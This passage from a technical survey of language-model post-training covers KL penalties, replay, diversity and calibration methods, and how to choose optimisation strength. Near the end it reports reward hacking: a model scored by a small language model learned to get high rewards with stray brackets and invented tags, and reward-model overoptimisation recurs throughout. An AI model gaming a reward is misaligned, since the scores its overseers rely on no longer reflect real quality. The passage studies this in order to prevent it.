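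The table does not show that these divergences avoid a loss. A model that has barely learned the preferences would probably keep most of its diversity, and a reverse-KL run stopped at 60% accuracy might have had as much entropy as the run with α = 0.3. JS is the most attractive option because its accuracy was almost the same as reverse KL's, but its gain in entropy was small. Forward KL and JS also made training unstable when Wang and colleagues subtracted them from the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, because their values varied over a much wider range than those of reverse KL.

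### Replaying the reference model's answers in RLVR

The results in RLVR are better. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first sample eight answers to each training question from the initial model. They put the questions it nearly always answers correctly into one set and the rest into another. They then train the model on the harder set with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty. On the easier set they use no reward, only a forward KL or JS term that keeps the model close to its own stored correct answers.

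With forward KL, this is supervised training on those answers, so it is a form of replay. GX-Chen and colleagues object that a forward KL penalty doesn't turn reward training into a mode-covering fit. That objection is weaker here because no reward pulls the model away from the fit on the same question.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Bird benchmark to write database queries. They also tested it on Spider, a second query benchmark, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column shows the average share of problems solved within 8 to 64 attempts.

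| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Replay, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Replay, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |
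| Replay of every question, JS | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 | – |

Replay with either divergence improved on plain GRPO in every column, including single-answer accuracy, so it did not reduce reward in this experiment. The gains came from the stored answers rather than from removing easy questions from reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues raised the weight of the JS term from 0.01 to 0.2, Bird accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.8% for one answer and from 68.1% to 72.4% for sixteen attempts.

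They blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity, but on Bird itself the reverse penalty did as well as forward KL over 16 attempts. The two differed on Spider and in mathematics. Replay also didn't restore everything, since both standard versions still scored below the untrained model over 16 attempts. Replaying answers to every training question scored higher over 16 attempts, but its single-answer accuracy fell below GRPO's.

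Li and colleagues recommend replaying only the 692 questions, out of 8,958, that the initial model got right in all eight attempts. This version scored 61.4% on Bird with one answer and 73.5% with sixteen attempts. Sampling happens once, before training, so it takes little compute, and the reference model doesn't need to stay in memory afterwards.

Their results on mathematics training were more mixed. For Llama, GRPO lowered the average over many attempts from 55.1% to 51.8%, while replay with forward KL lowered it only to 54.4%. For a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, GRPO raised the average from 65.4% to 67.7%, and replay with JS raised it to 70.7%.

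### Choosing more varied training pairs

DPO usually trains a model on the best and worst of several sampled responses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how that pair is chosen. It contrasts the most unusual response among those with high rewards with the most common response among those with low rewards. A threshold sets how far below the top reward a response can fall and still count as high. "Unusual" can mean that the response has a low probability under the model or contains rare words.

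The largest gains came on a task where many answers were equally good. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for random personas with a first name, a city and an occupation. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and raising the temperature sharply reduced quality. Ordinary DPO on fresh samples cut the average share of distinct attributes from 24% to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%. A separate reward model also scored the quality of DivPO's responses slightly higher than that of DPO's, and nearly every response from both models had the correct format. The task is almost ideal for DivPO, because the training reward depended only on the format, so no name earned a higher reward than another.

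When responses differed in quality, DivPO produced more diverse responses than DPO but lower-scoring ones. Its lists of five words that might appear in a story were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. They were still better and more varied than the untrained model's lists. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write full stories from each list.

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words | Quality score |
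|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |

At the 10% threshold, DivPO recovered half of the diversity that DPO had lost and kept just over half of the gain in quality. A model halfway between the untrained and DPO models would have done about the same. At the 30% threshold, the stories were more varied than the untrained model's but scored slightly worse. On full stories, DivPO therefore offered little that weaker optimisation wouldn't have. The test was indirect, since the trained models supplied only the words.

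### Penalising changes only among correct answers

Ordinary KL regularisation penalises the model for becoming more accurate. In the earlier example with four answers, where only A and B are correct, removing the wrong answers produces a KL of 0.36 nats even if A and B keep their original proportions. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising conditional KL instead, which compares the policy with the reference only among correct answers. Conditional KL is zero for a policy that keeps A and B in their original proportions, and 0.56 nats for one that always gives A.

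The estimated penalty for each correct sample is its log-ratio, log(policy probability / reference probability), minus the average log-ratio over the correct samples for that prompt. Wrong answers receive no penalty. If two correct answers have log-ratios of 1.0 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the first receives a penalty of 0.4 and the second a bonus of 0.4. Subtracting the average removes the part of the log-ratio that comes from higher accuracy.

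Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and the model was more accurate. This comparison suits the question, but it comes from one small model and one random seed.

The estimator also needs at least two correct samples for a prompt. With four samples, as in the shorter runs, a model that is right half the time meets this condition 69% of the time, but one that is right 10% of the time meets it only 5% of the time. The penalty therefore applies least often on hard problems. Because it is still a reverse KL, the penalty for dropping B entirely is also still capped.

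### Repairing calibration after training

Temperature scaling uses questions with known answers to choose the temperature. It does not reduce accuracy when the model gives its top answer, and it largely repaired the calibration of the preference-trained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that previous studies of language models consistently found it the most effective method, but also cites research that found it less effective than first reported. A single temperature cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence, and it does not correct confidence that the model states in words.

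Xiao and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model again on questions and answers from the relevant field. They argue that preference training teaches a model to favour one response strongly over another, and that the model then does the same with multiple-choice options even when it doesn't know the answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers uses the same log loss as pretraining, which favours calibration. Across several models and preference-training methods, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7%. They report that the models' language skills and knowledge held steady or improved.

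If fine-tuning continues in order to improve accuracy, calibration becomes harder to maintain. In that case, Xiao and colleagues add a second loss, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and moves the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy. They define an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. This can't be a general limit on ECE for the chosen answer, because a model could always bring that ECE to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. The threshold therefore describes what their fine-tuning can achieve rather than a necessary conflict between accuracy and ECE.

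SPL can prevent some miscalibration during preference training. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO worsened the supervised model's calibration, while SPL with a higher global temperature improved it, at similar accuracy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. A proper scoring rule is a score that is best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is a common example. If the model states confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (q − y)². For an answer with probability p of being right, the average penalty is

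p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. The absolute error |q − y| looks similar but rewards exaggeration, as the table shows for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

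A Brier penalty alone would be a poor reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% stated confidence. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues (2025), adds the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward with equal weights is p − p · (1 − p) = p². An answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49, and one that is right 30% of the time earns 0.09, so the model does best by choosing the answer more likely to be right. This holds for every p as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than correctness.

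In practice, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy compared with GRPO. They attribute this to a basic conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Their proof, as printed, holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration objective, so it leaves out the fact that an overconfident model can also become better calibrated by getting more answers right. If the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including that effect removes the conflict. The drop in accuracy more likely comes from how training handles the combined reward. Ma and colleagues also used RLCR as a baseline for their own method, so less careful tuning could explain part of the drop.

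The DCPO method has the model state its confidence after its reasoning and rewards the two parts separately. The confidence reward uses both the correctness of the individual answer and the average accuracy of all the answers sampled for that question. The average is much less noisy than a single answer. With eight samples and a true accuracy of 70%, its standard deviation is 0.16, compared with 0.46 for one answer. Used alone, however, the average would set the same confidence target for right and wrong answers to a question.

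DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and beat RLCR's by 4.3 points. Ma and colleagues report that it cut ECE to 0.128, from 0.435 in the model before RLVR. Accuracy also rose by about 12 points, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stayed the same, but ECE fell by much more than the accuracy gain alone would explain. The improvement applies to the model's stated confidence, and its token probabilities could remain as overconfident as before.

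### Protecting older skills

Mixing pretraining text into later training directly trains the model to keep what it learned from that text. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that this reduced the alignment tax without lowering human ratings, though some losses remained. In supervised fine-tuning, Bethune and colleagues found that a mixture with as little as 1% pretraining text prevented forgetting, as measured by loss on that text. Pretraining text may do less to protect skills learned in post-training, which were the most fragile in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments. Web text contains few examples of following format instructions, so protecting that skill probably requires replaying post-training data.

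Replay can also protect skills that it doesn't cover. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the stored answers were all database queries, yet replaying them prevented the fall in mathematics scores. On MATH500, for example, the score fell from 81.2% to 72.0% with GRPO but only to 80.8% with forward-KL replay. This fits the idea that staying close to the reference on new prompts limits forgetting elsewhere. But the reverse KL penalty also covered only queries, and it left the model worse at mathematics than no penalty. The GRPO result also shows that on-policy data doesn't fully prevent forgetting, though it usually reduces it by reinforcing answers the model already gives.

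Another option is to average the trained weights with the reference's weights, which needs no further training. By the approximation KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ, moving halfway back to the reference cuts KL to a quarter on both old and new prompts. Close to the reference, it also halves the gain in reward. Reward grows with √KL on the ideal training path too, so averaging would have no advantage there over training less. It could do better farther from the reference. For example, if accuracy on the new task rose by 20 points between the reference and the trained model, but 17 of those points had been gained by the midpoint, a developer could give up 3 points to remove most of the drift. The approximation may fail at that distance, so averaging would have to be tested. Testing takes little compute, because a developer can try many mixtures of the same two models.

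### Which losses can wait until after training?

Miscalibrated token probabilities are the clearest case of a loss that developers can repair after training, by adjusting the temperature or doing a short round of fine-tuning. Developers can also recover some lost answers by keeping the reference model available. In the earlier example of 100 problems, the trained model solved 80 of them in 256 attempts and could never solve the rest. If half of those attempts came from the base model, the expected total would be about 94. This requires running a second model and having a way to recognise a correct answer.

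Older skills and variety among correct answers are better protected during training than restored afterwards. Raising the sampling temperature recovers some variety, but it also makes bad text more likely. A later round of supervised training can restore more, as it did for Olmo 3's Instruct models, but this adds a training stage. Replay is the best-supported way to prevent both losses in RLVR without giving up reward, although the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments. If a model's stated confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, fixing it also requires training, because rescaling the confidence leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

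None of these experiments shows a way to preserve rare solutions to hard problems without a drawback. Li and colleagues' standard replay leaves out questions that the initial model usually gets wrong, and the conditional KL penalty has no effect when fewer than two samples are correct. Replaying every question preserved the most coverage but lowered single-answer accuracy. These methods also don't restore knowledge that training has truly erased, unless they teach it to the model again.

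## How should these losses enter the choice of optimisation strength?

Developers should weigh each loss against the gain in quality at every optimisation strength they consider. That usually means stopping before quality peaks, because quality barely changes near its peak while the losses may still be growing. How much earlier depends on how fast each loss is growing near the peak and how much that loss matters to the model's users.

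### How quality changes with drift

The standard curve for quality comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against smaller ones trained on its labels. With d for √KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: quality = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both formulas describe the rise and fall mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it went on to predict scores up to about 10. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. The size of the policy hardly mattered: models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

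The decline also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

The peak also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score reached by optimising against each one. With M comparisons, that score grew roughly with √(log M). Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, so 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 6 nats. They tested this by selecting and reweighting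 samples from a fixed model, not by training policies. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the scores about as well as √(log M).

That theory assumes reward estimates as good as the data allow, so quality levels off instead of falling. Once it has levelled off, further drift brings no benefit, and even a small growing loss is a reason to stop.

Quality can also peak and then fall when a program checks the answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with no KL penalty. They grouped the test problems by how often the starting model solved problems of that kind. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell by 1 to 2 points on each of the other four. The best stopping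 point therefore depended on which problems mattered.

### Why the best stopping point comes before the peak

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve gives quality as d · (1 − 0.1d), which peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, a KL divergence of 25 nats. These numbers are only illustrative, since best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion samples to reach 25 nats.

The same curve can be written as 2.5 − 0.1 · (d − 5)², which shows how flat it is near the top. Stopping at 16 nats instead of 25 reduces drift by 36% and quality by 4%. A small step back from the peak barely lowers quality but reduces any loss that is still growing there, so quality minus the loss must be highest at some point before the peak.

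| Side loss | Best KL | Quality there | Loss there | Quality minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 · √KL | 16 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 · KL | 11 | 2.22 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.8, all in the first nat | 25 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The last three losses are all 0.8 at 16 nats, but they move the optimum by different amounts. The one proportional to KL is growing fastest there, so it moves the optimum furthest. The one that is complete after the first nat doesn't move it, because stopping at 16 nats instead of 25 would recover none of the loss. It does affect whether to train the model this way at all, since a loss of 3 instead of 0.8 would exceed the highest quality available.

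Training for half as long may do little to preserve diversity, because most of the fall in entropy can come very early in training, as it did in Cui and colleagues' RLVR runs. It may also sacrifice useful accuracy.

The form of the loss also determines whether any training is worthwhile. When d is small, quality grows in proportion to d, while a loss proportional to KL grows in proportion to d², so a little drift is worthwhile however heavily that loss is weighted. A loss proportional to √KL also grows in proportion to d, so if its coefficient were 1 or more in this example, the best choice would be no training.

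The case for stopping early is even stronger under the reinforcement learning formula. If we choose its constants to give the same peak, 2.5 at 25 nats, its curve is flatter there than the best-of-n curve, so the same losses lower the optimum further. The loss of 0.2 · √KL moves the optimum to about 11 nats, compared with 16 for best-of-n, and the loss of 0.05 · KL moves it to about 8, compared with 11.

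### Weighted sums and hard limits

The examples above subtract the loss from quality, which assumes the two are in the same units. In practice, a developer has to decide how many points of accuracy would justify a 0.01 rise in ECE or the loss of one distinct story. The developer can then express these judgements as weights, subtract the weighted sum of the losses from quality, and choose the optimisation strength with the highest result.

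The alternative is to set a limit on each loss and maximise quality within all the limits. Suppose the loss, 0.05 · KL, must not exceed 0.4. Drift can then reach 8 nats, where quality is 2.03. Tightening the limit to 0.2 allows only 4 nats and lowers quality to 1.6.

Setting a limit on a loss implicitly gives that loss a weight relative to quality. At 8 nats, relaxing the limit slightly would gain about 1.5 units of quality per unit of loss, so a developer who refuses that trade values each unit of loss at least that much. At 4 nats the figure is 3. Calculating the weight is a useful check, because people often choose a round number for a limit without realising how much quality they give up. A limit of 1.5 would imply a weight of zero, because quality peaks before the loss gets that large.

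With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one skill can offset the complete loss of another. A model that gains 12 points on coding and loses 10 on following safety instructions scores higher overall if the weights are equal. Hard limits prevent this, but a loss just inside the limit then counts as harmless and one just outside as unacceptable. If every loss grows with drift, only the first limit the model reaches has any effect. With limits at 8, 12 and 20 nats, the model stops at 8, even if a small improvement in the other two losses would matter.

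A reasonable compromise is to set hard limits on losses that no gain elsewhere could justify, and to assign weights to the rest. Many projects limit KL itself, and Aouad and colleagues state the alignment problem in this form. Limiting KL is simpler, but it protects users only as well as KL predicts the losses, and the curves fitted to predict them often don't carry over to other tasks and training methods.

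### Who decides what a loss is worth?

The weight given to each loss should depend on the consequences of using the model, so the training data can't supply it. The people responsible for deployment have to set these weights, with help from people who know the field. The training team can tell them how much each choice would reduce quality.

For medical advice, the weight given to calibration should depend largely on how harmful errors are. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −5 and a refusal 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 83%. A model that states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time will answer them, and each answer will be worth 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.8 on average. If a tenth of all questions are like this, overconfidence lowers the average value per question by 0.08. To offset that, the model would have to answer correctly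 eight more questions per 100 that it would otherwise have refused.

Repeated sampling for formal proofs is almost the opposite case. The proof checker rejects wrong answers, so the model's confidence matters little, but its coverage matters a great deal. The simplest approach is to measure quality as pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the team can make per problem. In the earlier example of 100 problems, a team making one attempt should choose the trained model, and a team making 256 should choose the base model. Neither should subtract a separate penalty for lost diversity, because pass@k already accounts for it.

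In creative writing, how much weight to give lost diversity depends on how many outputs each person sees. Karouzos and colleagues found that both final Olmo 3 models beat the base model on more than 97% of story prompts, so someone who reads one story gets a better one. But a novelist looking for 16 different ideas gets the equivalent of fewer than three. The models that skipped supervised training kept nearly all the diversity but won only about half of the comparisons, so they gained little or no quality over the base model.

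Some of these losses affect people other than the user. If millions of people ask about the same political dispute, each may prefer the trained model's answer, but ratings of single answers would never show that they had all received the same one. Someone has to give that loss a weight deliberately, because individual users have little reason to complain about it.

### Choosing a strength from measured runs

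A developer could choose a strength as follows.

1. Before training, fix the measure of quality, the losses to count, and their weights or limits. Otherwise it is tempting to drop whichever loss rules out the favourite model.
2. Train at several values of β, or save checkpoints throughout a run, and repeat at least some settings with different random seeds. Include the reference model as the zero-drift option.
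3. Measure quality and every loss at each point, and plot them against the KL the model actually reached, on both training prompts and older ones.
4. Apply any repair that the deployed model would receive, such as temperature scaling, and count only the loss that remains.
5. Choose a point using the error bars, then test it again on questions that played no part in the choice.

Saving checkpoints from one run takes less compute than a sweep over β, and would give the same information if the KL penalty only slowed drift. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did act like early stopping, since the gold score depended on the KL reached, whatever the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, so it is worth checking with at least two values of β.

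Plotting against β can mislead because the same β can produce different models. When Shah and colleagues compared implementations of the penalty at β = 0.1, one did best on the training task and another did best on other tasks.

Error bars matter most near the peak, where several strengths give almost the same quality. If the standard error of quality in the worked example is 0.05, every point between about 18 and 33 nats is within one standard error of the peak, so noise could easily make any of them look best. But a loss of 0.05 · KL rises from 0.92 to 1.63 across that range. A sensible rule is to choose the point with the smallest losses among those whose quality is within one standard error of the best.

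Limits need a margin for the same reason. If forgetting must not exceed 3 points and the standard error is 1 point, a checkpoint measured at 2.5 has roughly a 30% chance of being over the limit. To be about 95% confident, the developer needs a measured loss below 1.4.

The best score in a set of checkpoints is also likely to be partly luck. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) evaluated their terminal agents every 100 steps for 500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks. Scores had a standard error of about 2 points. If all five checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's performance by about 2.3 points on average. They also reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they had not used to choose the checkpoint.

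Results on that second benchmark show how the decision can vary with the starting model. Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 29.6%, a gain that could justify some losses elsewhere. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 43.6% to 43.9%, a change well within the noise. If that benchmark were the only measure of benefit, almost any measurable loss would have been a reason not to train the larger model.

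### Cheaper ways to explore strengths

Decoding-time realignment imitates other values of β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the ideal policy. If a model is ideal for some β, the ideal policy for β/λ is proportional to

π_ref · (π_trained / π_ref)^λ

so it needs only the two models already available. At λ = 0 this is the reference, at λ = 1 it is the trained model, and at λ = 2 it corresponds to half the original β. In the 80/20 preference example, setting λ = 0.1 with a model trained at β = 0.1 lowers the majority's share from nearly 100% to 80%, the same as training at β = 1.

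Nobody can calculate this exactly for whole responses, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token, and the method samples from

λ · (trained model's scores) + (1 − λ) · (reference's scores)

after converting the result to probabilities. This ignores how a token affects the rest of the response, and it assumes the trained model reached the ideal policy for its β. It still worked well in their tests. They trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, imitated values from 0.2 to 0.01 and had another model judge the summaries of 1,000 posts. The results suggested that a smaller β would do better, and models retrained at smaller values confirmed it.

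The method doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find promising values of β and retraining only at those. A developer could also test each blend for calibration, diversity and older skills, but should repeat the tests on the retrained model, because a blend that matches it in judged quality may still differ in these losses. A developer could instead keep both models and vary the strength by user or task, which helps when users would choose different weights.

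Adaptive KL targets don't reduce the number of runs, but they put each run where the developer wants it on the plot. Lambert gives the formula for Ziegler and colleagues' controller:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

With a target of 6 nats and a current KL of 6.6, the controller raises β by 1%. Even at the maximum of 2% per update, β takes 35 updates to double, so the controller responds slowly to a sudden jump in KL. Three runs with targets of 2, 6 and 12 nats would give well-spaced KL values, whereas three runs with guessed values of β might all end at similar KLs. According to Lambert, most current projects have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty.

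Periodically resetting the reference lets one run cover a range of optimisation strengths. Each reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. Each round multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so three rounds at β = 0.3 give the same ideal policy as one round at β = 0.1. Checkpoints saved just before each reset should roughly correspond to β, β/2, β/3 and so on.

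In practice, resets can do better than that correspondence suggests. Ackermann and colleagues compared them with a range of fixed β values on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as judge. No fixed value matched the resets, and the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%. They attribute the gain to longer training in each round, which settles the policy in regions where the reward model is more accurate. The gain conflicts with the idea that quality depends only on the KL reached, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with and without resets.

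Resetting the reference model during training makes it easy to underestimate total drift. Gao and colleagues suggest, as a simplification, that √KL adds up across rounds. Four rounds of 1 nat each would then leave the model 16 nats from where it started, although the KL penalty never measured more than 1 nat. Developers who use resets should keep the original reference model and measure every loss against it.

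### When staying close preserves faults

Drift from the reference can bring improvements that people want, and a strict limit can prevent them. When Liu and colleagues asked how to make a fake credit card, the supervised reference model gave instructions, while the preference-trained model advised against it. In another test, which involved rewriting a list of arguments, blends of the reference and trained models added invented claims when they stayed close to the reference. A stronger setting removed these claims, but the strongest settings copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

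A KL limit is especially restrictive when the reference is nearly always wrong. Suppose the reference complies with 90% of harmful requests. Reducing that to 1% requires a KL of at least 2.2 nats on those prompts, even if nothing else about the answers changes. With a limit of 1 nat per prompt, no policy could get the rate below 31%.

A limit on average KL over all prompts restricts the correction much less. If harmful requests make up 1% of prompts, the correction adds only 0.022 nats to the average. A model can therefore change completely on a rare kind of prompt without noticeably raising average KL, so a low average does not guarantee that rare skills have survived. When the faults are widespread, it is usually better to improve the reference with more supervised training and then measure drift from the improved version.

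### Current recipes

Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, states that its developers removed the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics sometimes did best with a weak penalty or none.

The case for removing the penalty is strongest when the reward is hard to game. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. In half the runs a program checked the answers, and in the others a small language model scored them. The table shows test accuracy.

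| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when the program was the judge. When the language model was the judge, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model, which otherwise learned to get high scores with stray brackets and invented tags. The last column shows the paper's own method, which penalises steep gradients in the reward and leaves the policy free to drift. It was the most accurate in every row, so a KL penalty isn't the only defence against proxy gaming. But these figures measure only the trained task, and a model allowed to drift further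 could still lose more of its calibration or older skills.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links β = 0 to a risk of forgetting, but training with β = 0 doesn't always cause it. Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way, and it improved on tasks outside its training set, from 46% to 55% on fixing real software bugs and from 72% to 93% on competition mathematics. Both tests let the model use a terminal, which it had practised in training, so they are weaker evidence about unrelated abilities such as translation.

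Recipes without a penalty usually still limit a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being updated. In large systems, the two can differ slightly because the generating copy is a few steps older or runs on different software. Ivison and colleagues leave out tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This keeps each update reliable, but many small updates can still take a model far from its starting point. The number of steps, the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint then determine the optimisation strength.

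GLM-5's developers accept some forgetting during training and repair it in a final stage, which uses the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. The model answers prompts from each teacher's reinforcement learning data and, for each token, receives a reward of log(teacher's probability / its own probability). On average, that reward is minus the reverse KL from the model to the teacher at that token. The reasoning stage has no KL penalty, but in the final stage the KL is the whole objective, with several references instead of one. A recipe like this should be judged by the losses that remain after the final stage, including any in skills that the teachers' prompts don't exercise.
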